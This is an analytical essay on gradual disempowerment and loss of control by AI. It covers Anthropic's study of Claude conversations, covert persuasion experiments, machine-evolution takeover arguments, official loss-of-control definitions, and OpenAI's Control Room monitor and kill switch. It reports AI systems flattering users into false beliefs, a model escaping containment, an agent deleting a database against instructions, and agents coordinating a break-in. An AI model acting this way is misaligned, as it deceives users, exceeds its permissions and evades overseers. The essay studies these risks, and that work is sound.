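The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland even though endangered species live there. She might know the facts but absorb the chatbot's view that economic needs come first. Or she might care about the forest, run short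 of time, and submit a chatbot-drafted comment that misstates her position.

This definition applies to a single occasion, regardless of what abilities the person keeps. The woman who sent the drafted comment could still write the next one herself, so disempowerment in this sense is not yet a loss of control.

### From transcripts to rates

One Claude model discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, so the ratings measure the potential for disempowerment. In a mild case involving actions, a user might ask "should I send this now?" but keep the final say. In a severe one, the user hands over many decisions in several areas of life. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

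| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In some severe cases involving beliefs, users said intelligence agencies were watching them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". In cases involving actions, it wrote complete romantic messages for users and advised them how many hours to wait before sending them.

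About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% in software development. Signs of actual harm were rarer. Users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users in the second group had sent a message Claude drafted and then regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". Severe potential to distort beliefs was also rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

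These figures are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. Opus 4.5 came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

### Approval at the time and afterwards

The researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. A shift towards personal topics cannot fully explain the rise, because the rate also rose within those topics.

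A change in which conversations users rate might explain the rise. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 400 are complaints about failed tasks and 30 are potentially disempowering. If better models cut the complaints to 100, the same 30 would make up 4.3% of the total instead of 3%. The researchers could not rule this out. They also noted that the rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it built up over months instead of jumping at the release.

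Users gave a thumbs up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others. Approval was below average when they seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgements or scripts, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they still held those beliefs and so had no regrets.

An experiment found a similar problem with approval. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot. People whose chatbot argued for the theory came away trusting AI more, and rated the chatbot as more informative than did people whose chatbot argued against it.

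### What the transcripts leave out

The transcripts don't show what happened after a conversation ended, such as whether the user sent the message or later regretted it, so the counts of actual harm are probably too low. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they could not track people who gradually stopped making their own decisions.

The study has no comparison group either. A friend might have given the same bad advice about the same boyfriend. The study doesn't measure how often friends do this, so it cannot show how much judgement people lost by asking Claude. The users of one company's chatbot may also differ from everyone else. Anthropic concedes that AI companies often publish analyses of questions they chose themselves, and it has let three outside institutions design their own studies of Claude's usage data.

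### Flattery or convenience?

Over-optimisation could produce this pattern. If users approve of flattering or directive answers and developers train models on that approval, the models will give more of them, even when users end up worse off. The pattern could also come from drift, with people handing over decisions because it is easier.

The higher ratings fit the first explanation, but the researchers also tested whether training would encourage disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw such answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used a reward model, trained to score helpful, honest and harmless answers highly, to select the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large batches. The share of disempowering answers among those selected hardly changed as the batches grew, though it should have risen if the reward model gave them higher scores.

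This counts against a strong form of the over-optimisation explanation, though the test was mild. By Gao and colleagues' measure of distance, picking the best of 32 answers moves a model only half as far as their largest run did. Sonnet 4.5 had also already been trained, so any habit it had learned from users' approval would have been present in all 32 answers.

There is better evidence that users play a large part. They typically asked for verdicts and scripts, with questions like "what should I do?", and seldom pushed back. Anthropic describes people as voluntarily giving up their judgement, with Claude "obliging rather than redirecting". It also reports that each generation of Claude has flattered users less than the last, while potentially disempowering conversations became more common among those that users rated. If both trends are real, flattery is unlikely to be the main cause of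 the rise.

People may also defer to AI because of what they believe about it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people assumed an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it. A model wrote the replies in both groups, so flattery learned in training cannot explain the difference.

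Over-optimisation seems more plausible as an explanation for distorted beliefs, and drift for delegated actions. Where Claude could distort beliefs, it most often did so by agreeing too readily, and most of these conversations escalated as users built on each confirmation. Where users handed over actions, they usually kept coming back at a steady rate for the next instruction. Observation alone cannot settle which explanation is right. A better test would randomly assign users to one of two versions of a model, only one of which was trained on approval ratings. If people defer mainly for convenience, the two groups should hand over about the same number of decisions.

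The difference affects which remedy would work. Developers could collect ratings weeks later, when users know how the advice turned out. That should help with scripts that people regret, but not with false beliefs, because people continue to rate those conversations highly. If people are handing over decisions for convenience, a less flattering assistant would still write their messages for them.

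### Serving people's intentions while changing them

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that people could lose agency even to a truthful system that does what they want. A person's surroundings partly shape their intentions, and an AI system they consult all the time becomes part of those surroundings. A system that aims to satisfy people can solve harder problems for them, or it can make their wants simpler and easier to predict, which may take less work. People might not notice, because they can feel in control of a choice that another agent has shaped.

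They therefore want AI systems to protect agency as a separate objective, and propose a research field called "agency foundations" to work out how. They define agency as the future availability of worthwhile goals that a person could achieve. Each goal gets a value based on how much it would contribute to the person's well-being and how achievable it is, and agency is the sum of these values. They multiply the new value of any goal that has declined by a weight, to stop a gain in one goal from offsetting losses in others. The system then picks the action with the best combination of expected human approval and agency, counting the agency of everyone affected.

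In this invented example, the weight is 0.2.

| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Plain sum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| After action A | 25 | 4 | 4 | 33 | 26.6 |
| After action B | 33 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 33 |

Under the plain sum, both actions score higher than doing nothing. Under the weighted sum, A correctly scores lower than doing nothing, but B, which is worse, still scores higher because zero multiplied by any weight is zero. As written, the definition does not penalise the complete loss of a goal, which the weight was meant to prevent. Subtracting a penalty for every point lost would fix this. With a penalty of 1 per point, A scores 21 and B scores 13.

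Mitelut and his co-authors also simulated a person choosing 10,000 times among four options with the same average reward. When only random influences changed how much the person valued each option, the person kept choosing all four. They then added an AI system that recommended whichever option it predicted the person would value most. Each recommendation made that option slightly more attractive, by an amount 1/200 the size of the random influences. The person ended up choosing a single option almost every time.

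Such a small nudge can matter because it accumulates, as a model's systematic errors do. Over 10,000 choices, random pushes of size 1 typically leave a net shift of about 100, while nudges of 1/200, all in the same direction, add up to 50. The nudges also reinforce themselves, since the system recommends whatever is already ahead. A weaker nudge would take longer to have this effect, but a hard limit on how far the system could shift any value kept all the options in use.

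The simulation makes the argument clearer, but its result follows from the assumptions that every recommendation makes an option more attractive and that the person never gets bored or suspicious. Researchers would have to measure whether real people behave this way.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports such a test with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved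 them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The large effect of open persuasion fits earlier results. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than championship debaters and professional canvassers, apparently because it supplied more information faster. However, Velez and colleagues think survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make anyone sit through such a conversation. Open persuasion also need not weaken anyone's judgement. Simon (*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, 2026) distinguishes it from manipulation because open persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject.

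Covert influence can be much stronger when people ask for advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about choices such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option. These advisers shifted preferences towards worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, yet more than three-quarters of users called them helpful.

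People probably hold firmer views on economic policy than on fitness trackers, and they had not asked the covert chatbot to change their minds. The users in Anthropic's study mostly asked for guidance, often about relationships. The 1-point result is therefore reassuring about politics but is weaker evidence about private life.

### Could effects this small add up?

One point every eight weeks would come to about 6.5 points a year if none of it wore off. But *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that only 36–42% of the effect of a persuasive conversation remained after a month. If 40% of the total shift carried over from each eight-week period to the next, the total would never exceed 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7 points. If instead the 40% that remained after the first month were permanent, the shift would keep growing by about 2.6 points a year. Small effects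 can therefore keep adding up only if part of each one is permanent.

They would also have to be in the same direction. The covert chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so in an evenly divided country its effects would largely cancel out. A company that pushed everyone in one direction could reduce a 50.5% majority to 49.5%.

Many people can also get similar advice from AI without anyone planning it. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans and gave a randomly chosen group up to five minutes to discuss inflation and their finances with an AI assistant. The assistant generally recommended spending less, and its advice changed planned and actual spending. Spending less may be sensible for one household, but if millions of households cut back at once, they reduce one another's incomes.

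People keep control even after a large shift in opinion if they can still change their minds. A country that votes for a bad policy because of a chatbot can repeal it at the next election. Reliance on AI would threaten that ability only if it left so many people less able to judge for themselves that the rest could not make up for it. The closest measure in Anthropic's study is severe dependence on Claude for everyday functioning, which was rare, appearing in about 1 in 2,500 conversations. Some of these users asked whether to shower or eat first. Researchers cannot tell from a single conversation whether the dependence began with Claude or with an earlier crisis.

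Costello and colleagues found in experiments that after a chatbot had promoted a conspiracy theory, correcting its false claims reversed the effect. Correction protects people as long as someone notices the error and the people it misled are willing to listen. It would protect them much less if they relied on the same assistant that had misled them to correct it.

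## A machine economy that makes Earth unfit for people

In the cases so far, people lose control because they stop working, checking or deciding. Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen, who has presented Landry's argument to a wider audience, describe a drift that would continue without people taking part. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, which shares its name with their theory, argues that evolutionary pressure would gradually change a self-sufficient machine ecosystem towards expanding itself, until Earth became uninhabitable for biological life. It argues that this would happen whatever the makers intended, and that the only protection would be never to build such an ecosystem.

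### How the drift would work

Ellen's *The Control Problem* (2023) is about machinery that learns, and that runs, repairs and replaces its own parts without human help. This machinery could be a single mind or an economy so automated that it no longer needs people to maintain it.

Parts wear out, so the machinery has to run the mines, chemical plants and chip factories that make replacements. The replacements and their software differ from the originals, partly because of damage and partly because the machinery learns new code and connects old components in new ways. Some differences have side effects that happen to preserve the changed parts or produce more of them, so those parts become more common.

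Suppose, for example, that two versions of the software for running a chip factory work equally well, but one saves time by venting a toxic gas. Factories that run this version make more chips, so they equip more of the new factories, which get the same software. Neither version has a goal about the air. Ellen contrasts this with instrumental convergence, which requires a planner with goals.

The conditions machines need barely overlap with those people need. Making chips involves melting silicon at about 1,400 °C, and finished chips run best in the cold, while people need to live near room temperature. Ellen considers temperature an easy case, because machines can measure it and control it locally. The worry is about the many subtler conditions that nobody is tracking.

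To prevent harm, a controller has to detect what is happening, model it, simulate what will follow, compare the result with what people need, and correct any mismatch. Each step misses some effects. If each handled 99% of the effects that reached it, the whole loop would handle 0.99⁵, or about 95%. The other 5% matters more than its size suggests, because the controller removes only the harmful variants it detects and leaves the rest to multiply.

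Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmful variant makes up one part in a million and multiplies 5% a year faster than the others. It matches them in number after about 280 years. If inspectors remove 10% of it every year, it shrinks instead. But suppose one in a thousand copies of the variant has a heritable feature that hides it from inspectors. This hidden strain starts at one part in a billion and catches up in about 425 years, so inspection delays the outcome by less than 150 years.

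### What is observed and what is claimed in principle

| Step | Kind of claim | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery must replace its parts, and the replacements vary | Empirical | Checking might remove nearly all harmful variation |
| Variants that secure their own conditions spread | General principle of natural selection | It applies only if such variants arise and their copies inherit the trait |
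| Machines and people need different conditions | Empirical | Machines could use other materials or live elsewhere |
| No controller can correct enough of the effects | Claimed in principle | Ellen gives no formal proof |

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (Petillo, 2024) divides the argument into nine claims. Petillo claims only that the argument is plausible, and Ellen agrees that the crux is the claim that a superintelligence would need more control to keep its values than any system could have. Petillo illustrates this claim with two physical systems. We can predict the pressure of a gas because the movements of its molecules average out, but we cannot predict the paths of three bodies orbiting one another for long because tiny measurement errors keep growing. If the world is more like the three bodies, even a superintelligence will fail to foresee the effects of its actions.

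But a controller does not have to foresee everything, just as a thermostat can keep a room at 20 °C without tracking individual air molecules. Almost certainly, no controller can correct every effect of a global machine economy, but this does not show that it would miss the ones that kill people. Ellen recognises that the question is whether the control available is at least as great as the control required, and the answer depends on quantities that nobody has estimated.

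Ellen also quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who complained in 2021 that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that people can solve the problem of controlling AI. This is a fair criticism of a field that assumes a solution exists, but the lack of a proof that the problem can be solved doesn't prove that it can't be. Mitchell, a critic who debated Ellen at length, concluded that the arguments show at most that the problem can't be solved in practice. Ellen replied that this would be reason enough to restrict AI development. That seems right, and the case for caution would be easier to accept without the claim that control is impossible.

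### Could machines check their own copies?

A commenter on Ellen's *The convergent dynamic we missed* (2023) points out that computers already copy information extremely reliably. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file, shows whether the file has changed. An AI could also run many copies of itself that inspect one another and shut down any that are corrupted. If ten independent checks each miss one corrupted copy in 1,000, together they miss one in 10³⁰. We would then expect none of 10²⁰ corrupted copies to survive, so selection would have no corrupted variants to act on.

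Ellen answers that such methods work for single bits but not for a neural network's mistakes, or for interactions across a whole automated industry. A checksum needs a correct original to compare with, but machinery that learns is supposed to change. The checks may also all miss the same faults. If one corrupted copy in a billion has a fault that none of the ten checks can detect, 10¹¹ of those 10²⁰ copies pass.

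Ellen's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks exact copying solves the whole problem. However, a system could keep its goals and inspection rules fixed, and check those exactly, while letting other parts learn. Whether fixed rules could detect harm from newly learned behaviour is an engineering question that the argument does not settle.

### Other materials and other planets

The same commenter suggests that an AI that noticed the danger could move onto biological hardware, or build most of its industry on uninhabited planets. Ellen replies that a system made like living tissue would no longer be artificial and would lack the abilities of standardised hardware. In the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a defender of the theory accepts that it would apply little or not at all to bioengineered creatures doing the work of advanced AI, unless they later moved their minds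 onto machines. Under the theory, then, the danger depends on what the workers are made of, and intelligence alone does not produce it.

Ellen compares the idea of machines leaving Earth to an invasive species in Australia deciding to move to another island. Moving uses resources, so any machines that stayed behind would have an advantage. This argument assumes that nothing can make them all leave.

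### Could one system suppress selection?

Mitchell doubted that assumption, arguing that cows survive in India because the Hindu majority has refused for many generations to eat them. A machine civilisation might likewise have a culture that forbade exploiting Earth, backed by many safeguards that would all have to fail at once. Ellen responded that cows need nearly the same environment as people, and that almost all machines would have to show restraint. Ellen also argued that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, which is too young to count against an argument about evolution. But if selection takes more than 4,000 years to erode a culture, it may also take more than a few centuries to erode a machine's safeguards, unless machines evolve much faster.

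A well-meaning superintelligence might also foresee that it would become dangerous and shut itself down. Petillo answers that it might notice too late. If it had already spread across the world, shutting down could give an advantage to the parts that were hardest to switch off. A system still inside a laboratory would have a much better chance of shutting itself down successfully.

Ellen objects that critics assume their conclusion when they call the system aligned, since the dispute is about whether it could stay aligned. But Ellen's side also assumes its conclusion, that a coordinated system's parts will escape its control. Petillo compares such a system to a body, whose parts also vary and multiply and whose immune system suppresses most cancers but not all, and leaves open whether a superintelligence would do better or worse.

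### How long it would take

Ellen says the theory applies over decades to centuries, and Landry estimates that selection would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in under 500 years. One reader had suspected that the theory works only over infinite time, in which anything possible eventually happens. Ellen gives several reasons for the faster pace. Machines can reuse abilities that people have already built into them, and code copies quickly between standardised parts. Factories make new hardware in days or months, while people take decades to grow up. Conditions on Earth are also far from what machines need, so they would have a lot to change.

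These are reasons to expect machines to evolve faster than animals, but the figure of 500 years doesn't follow from them. In the invented example, lowering the harmful variant's advantage from 5% to 1% a year raises the time it needs from about 280 years to about 1,400. A civilisation with that long to respond might find remedies that nobody can now describe, though it would also have more time to make mistakes.

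### The Lethal Reality Hypothesis

*The Lethal Reality Hypothesis* (2026) argues that extinction is the default for every civilisation, with or without AI, because a civilisation can survive in only a tiny share of possible states. A civilisation that keeps changing its surroundings will probably leave those states unless something strong prevents it. Small risks also accumulate. At a 1% chance of extinction per century, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%.

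The small share of states in which people could survive does not establish much by itself. A living body is also a very unlikely arrangement of matter, but it persists because it keeps repairing itself. The author makes this point too, so the argument depends on whether civilisation can repair itself in a comparable way.

The author also expects us to live close to the edge of what is survivable, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its surface. In a 100-dimensional cube, only 13% of the volume (0.98¹⁰⁰) is more than 1% of the cube's width from every face. A commenter replies that this need not put us in danger, because the limits we live near may be limits on physical constants, such as the strength of a nuclear force, which don't change.

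The author also attributes civilisation's lack of a mechanism for staying safe to optimisation. The author imagines good evidence that Cthulhu, a monster from horror fiction, will wake in 200 years and destroy humanity unless people spend a large but affordable sum on preparing. Leaders who spend it lose ground to rivals who put the money into growth or weapons. Competition would favour preparation only if disasters were frequent enough to be worth preparing for and mild enough to leave survivors who could learn from them, which extinction does not.

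The same commenter replies that countries did pay for a distant common benefit when they phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, worldwide. The author accepts that most of this commenter's more optimistic picture could easily be right. One success does not refute a claim about what usually happens, and the CFC agreement was fairly cheap, so it is weaker evidence about dangers that cost more to prevent.

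The author considers instrumental convergence the best counterargument, since nearly every goal requires staying alive. The same tendency that makes the machine dangerous in the paperclip story could save a civilisation here, if enough of its members acted on it in time. Contrary to Ellen's theory, the author also thinks a superintelligence could escape the pressure towards extinction.

### A smooth transition that still goes wrong

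*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (Raemon, 2025) starts from much more hopeful assumptions. In its scenario, superintelligent systems are somewhat kind, people learn from experiments on weaker AI, defensive systems contain runaway machines, and Earth begins as a protected zone. But nobody fully solves alignment or builds permanent safeguards. Raemon tentatively guesses that most biological humans would still die, or die out, 10 to 80 years later, and he considers even 80 years very unrealistic. Others might have their minds copied into computers, perhaps without clear consent, or have to give up their humanity to keep up.

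The reasoning draws on the economist Robin Hanson. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify, and at least some lineages will be "grabby", meaning that they spread and take resources as fast as they can. While the solar system has plenty of unclaimed matter, the other lineages can spare the Earth. Once that matter runs out, the grabby lineages hold more of everything, and their descendants are grabby too. This could happen quickly, because minds that run 1,000 times as fast as ours would experience a thousand years in one calendar year.

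Optimisation plays a larger role here than in Ellen's theory, because selection acts on minds that deliberately gather resources. Raemon also sees a different remedy, thinking that superintelligences would probably see the danger and could agree on a permanent safeguard if they did so before minds that no longer cared became dominant. One commenter worries that whoever built such a safeguard would hold inescapable power, and compares the task to planning for the internet after seeing a steam engine in 1712.

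Another commenter notes that if a region of space can be defended perfectly, slower lineages would lose the rest of the universe but survive. Raemon doubts that any defence would hold against whoever had first seized the resources of stars and galaxies. But light takes more than four years to reach us from the nearest star beyond the Sun, and about 2.5 million years from the nearest large galaxy, so any attacker within 80 years would have to rely on the solar system and a few neighbouring stars. The argument therefore better supports the conclusion that people would end up with a tiny share of the universe than the conclusion that they would die within decades.

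### Natural selection as the optimiser

Making each machine less ambitious would not prevent the outcome that Landry and Ellen describe, because no machine's ambition causes it. The outcome therefore does not depend on how intensely anything optimises, unless natural selection itself counts as the optimiser. Ellen warns against treating selection as if it had motives. For example, small dinosaurs did not grow feathers in order to fly.

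Market competition counted as an optimiser without having motives, and the same test applies to selection among machine parts. The search comes from variation among the parts, and the score is the number of copies of each part. While people run the factories, they mostly copy parts that are useful to them, so the score is a rough proxy for a standard, usefulness to people. Once the machinery maintains itself, parts can multiply whether or not they are useful to people. Supporters of the over-optimisation account can reasonably call this an example of Goodhart's law.

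Even so, their remedy would probably only delay the harm. People could weaken selection by replacing parts less often or copying fewer of them, and in the invented example a weaker advantage delays the harm by more than a thousand years. If Ellen is right about the limits of control, the harmful variants still take over eventually. Gentler pursuit would help more in the other two arguments, where rival countries and grabby minds compete deliberately.

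People can still correct a machine economy, but Ellen thinks nobody can after the machinery becomes self-sufficient. Before then, people could keep an essential step, such as making chips, in human hands. Machines that made the Earth unlivable would then cut off their own supply of parts, much as states that ruined their citizens once lost their taxpayers and soldiers. Keeping that step in human hands would be expensive, because any country that automated it could produce more cheaply than the countries that did not.

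## What official definitions and safety proposals guard against

Most official definitions of loss of control describe an AI system escaping the people running it, rather than a slower loss of control. These definitions influence what developers test for and report, and which safeguards they build. A government is unlikely to pay for a safeguard as expensive as keeping chip-making in human hands unless it regards a slow loss of control as a danger.

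### Five definitions

In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research looked for an agreed meaning of "loss of control" and found none. Older industries also use the term loosely. In the nuclear industry, it can mean either a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source.

Four public documents show how much the meaning of "loss of control" varies for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), summarises the evidence for governments. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), lists research that more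 than 100 contributors consider urgent.

| Document | What counts as loss of control | Is gradual loss covered? |
|---|---|---|
| *Safety Report* | AI systems undermine human control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible | Partly, in a separate chapter on personal autonomy |
| EU code | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Only if a model becomes uncontrollable |
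| California's law | Loss of control of an advanced model causes death or injury | No |
| *Singapore Consensus* | Advanced AI operates outside human control with no clear way back, even if people gave up control passively | Yes |
| *Playbook* | An event does great damage and is difficult or impossible to contain | No |

The EU code refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this includes a coding agent that wiped a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing. Stix and colleagues think that reading goes too far, because the code concerns risks with a significant effect on the EU market. But the code's wording does not cover a ministry's AI system that does whatever the ministry asks, even if citizens no longer have any influence over the ministry.

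California's law is narrower still. It defines catastrophic risk by the harm from a single incident, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The definition therefore does not cover a loss of influence spread over thirty years.

The chapter on autonomy in the *Safety Report* is mainly about individuals. For example, Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by 6% within three months of getting AI support. Such studies help assess whether people keep their own judgement, but they would not detect a parliament's loss of influence over the government.

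The *Singapore Consensus* has the broadest definition. It cites the argument for gradual disempowerment and calls for informed discussion of how to keep meaningful human control over institutions. Yet the priorities it gives policymakers under "loss of control" are tests that models cannot game, red lines for dangerous abilities, checks on AI supervisors and measures of how far AI research has been automated. None of these would track people's influence over institutions, partly because the document covers only technical research.

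Companies' tests have the same gap. They check for abilities such as deception, evading oversight and self-copying, so an obedient system that processes tax returns would pass all of them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks and notes that companies' assessments typically cover the sudden kind. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 also excluded indirect undermining of human control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies the European and Californian rules, covers released models, but it covers internal models only in some cases, for risks from circumventing oversight.

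A narrow definition suits a law on reporting incidents, because a company cannot report an event that has no date. Stix and colleagues also warn that a vague definition could lead people to raise false alarms. A narrow definition becomes a problem only if no other law or test covers gradual loss of control.

### Apollo's degrees of severity

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions. They could estimate the economic damage in 12 of these, and used the estimates to separate three degrees:

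- **Deviation** causes limited harm and is easy to contain. An example is an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage but people can eventually contain it, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and affects all of humanity. The other four scenarios belong here, and all of them end in extinction.

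The line between the first two is about $1.4 billion in damage. That figure is the threshold, adjusted for inflation, that the American government used in 2011 to decide which cyberattacks on data were national events. Stix and colleagues do not count Deviation as loss of control, though they accept that some cases may be early warnings. The July break-in at Hugging Face would probably be a Deviation on this scale unless it did more than $1.4 billion of damage, however much it revealed about what agents can do together.

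The scale is meant to reflect both how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt, but it uses the same damage estimate for both. A permanent loss that did little economic damage would therefore rank below a more damaging accident from which everybody recovers. Gradual disempowerment might not register at all. People lost most of their say over production in the invented economy, where their share fell to 5%, but the economic damage was negative because the economy grew from 100 to 10,000. Stix and colleagues left disempowerment out because it was too uncertain for their method, though they recognise that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which it is hard to tell when control was lost.

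### Loss of control as broken feedback

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, can detect slower failures. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies it to systems that contain AI. In STPA, a controller tries to keep a process within safe limits. It acts on the process through an actuator, monitors the results through a sensor, and chooses its next action using a model of how the process works. People lose control when the process leaves its safe limits and the controller does not bring it back.

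The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draws the control structure. The analyst then asks which actions would be unsafe if the controller took them, failed to take them or took them at the wrong time. Finally, the analyst looks for possible causes of each unsafe action, such as a bad sensor, a delay or an outdated picture of the process.

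Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 claims for housing benefit a month and wrongly refuses 50. Of those 50 people, 40% appeal, so the manager sees 20 appeals. She investigates if there are more than 30 in a month. The office then adds a chatbot that explains refusals politely, and only 10% of wrongly refused people now appeal. Later, rents change and the claims system starts wrongly refusing 100 people a month. The manager sees 10 appeals, down from 20 before the chatbot, and concludes that the system has improved. Without the chatbot, there would have been 40 appeals and she would have investigated.

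The manager is the controller, and her unsafe action is failing to investigate. The appeals are her sensor, and the chatbot has weakened it. No part has broken down, since the claims system applies what it learned in training, the chatbot answers questions and the manager follows her rule. The remedy is a sensor that does not depend on complaints. If she checked 200 random decisions a month, she would find about 10 errors before the rents changed and about 20 afterwards.

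Barrett and colleagues stress that a system can become hazardous even if every AI in it works exactly as its developers trained it to, which is also a premise of the gradual disempowerment argument. But they have worked out their method only for a simple control system. They have not yet fully addressed systems with many AI agents or with no single controller, and the Production Web has both features. The method also helps a controller keep control, but it does not establish whether that controller serves anyone else.

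### Limiting how hard a system searches

A different kind of safeguard is meant to prevent over-optimisation. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed the quantiliser, a system that chooses a good plan without looking for the best one. It starts with plans from a base process that people trust, such as those a sensible employee might suggest. It ranks the plans by their proxy score, keeps a top fraction, and picks one of them at random.

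Suppose the base process produces 1,000 equally likely plans, with scores spread evenly up to 100. The highest-scoring plan is a disaster because it exploits a flaw in the proxy.

| Method | Average score | Chance of choosing the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Pick any plan at random | about 50 | 0.1% |
| Pick at random from the top 10% | about 95 | 1% |
| Pick at random from the top 1% | about 99.5 | 10% |
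| Pick the best plan | 100 | 100% |

The 10% quantiliser gets most of the available score while reducing the chance of disaster from certainty to 1%. In general, a quantiliser that keeps a fraction q of the plans makes no outcome more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base process. Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, since it makes no answer more than n times as likely. But that guarantee offers little protection when n is 60,000, as in the largest run by Gao and colleagues, because a harmful answer could then become up to 60,000 times as likely.

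A quantiliser does not require anyone to estimate where further optimisation starts to do harm, unlike the limit that Maier and colleagues propose. It does require a base process in which disasters are rare, and rarer still if the system makes many decisions. Suppose one in a million of an ordinary tester's plans would involve attacking an outside company. A 1% quantiliser could choose such a plan up to once in 10,000 attempts, so 20,000 agents choosing one plan each could make up to two attacks on average. In July, one agent was enough to find a way in for hundreds.

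A quantiliser also doesn't protect against harm the base process already does. In gradual disempowerment, the harmful plans are ordinary, such as replacing a tax official with cheaper software. A sensible employee might well suggest that, so a quantiliser might too.

### Stopping a system in time

On the loss-of-control account, being able to halt AI systems in practice is a priority. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed in September, when a research model got out of a restricted training environment. A kill switch may fail when people need it if nobody has tested it under realistic conditions.

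OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's central system for stopping models in its research infrastructure. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how. A monitoring model examines another model's reasoning and actions. If it finds a serious enough problem, it sends the job's identifier to Control Room. When the job next requests output, the computers running the model check whether it still has permission and refuse the request. The delay arises because these computers briefly store earlier permissions, and OpenAI aims to eliminate it.

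If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the computers reject all requests until it works again. An agent that disabled Control Room to avoid being stopped would therefore have its own requests rejected.

The 35 seconds are usually the shortest part of the wait. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a rule OpenAI announced in August that gives staff 30 minutes to confirm that an alert is a false alarm before the flagged process stops. If both time limits are reached, the 35 seconds make up about 2% of the time between alert and halt. The time before an alert can be much longer. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to investigate came 11 days after the agents set up their second message board.

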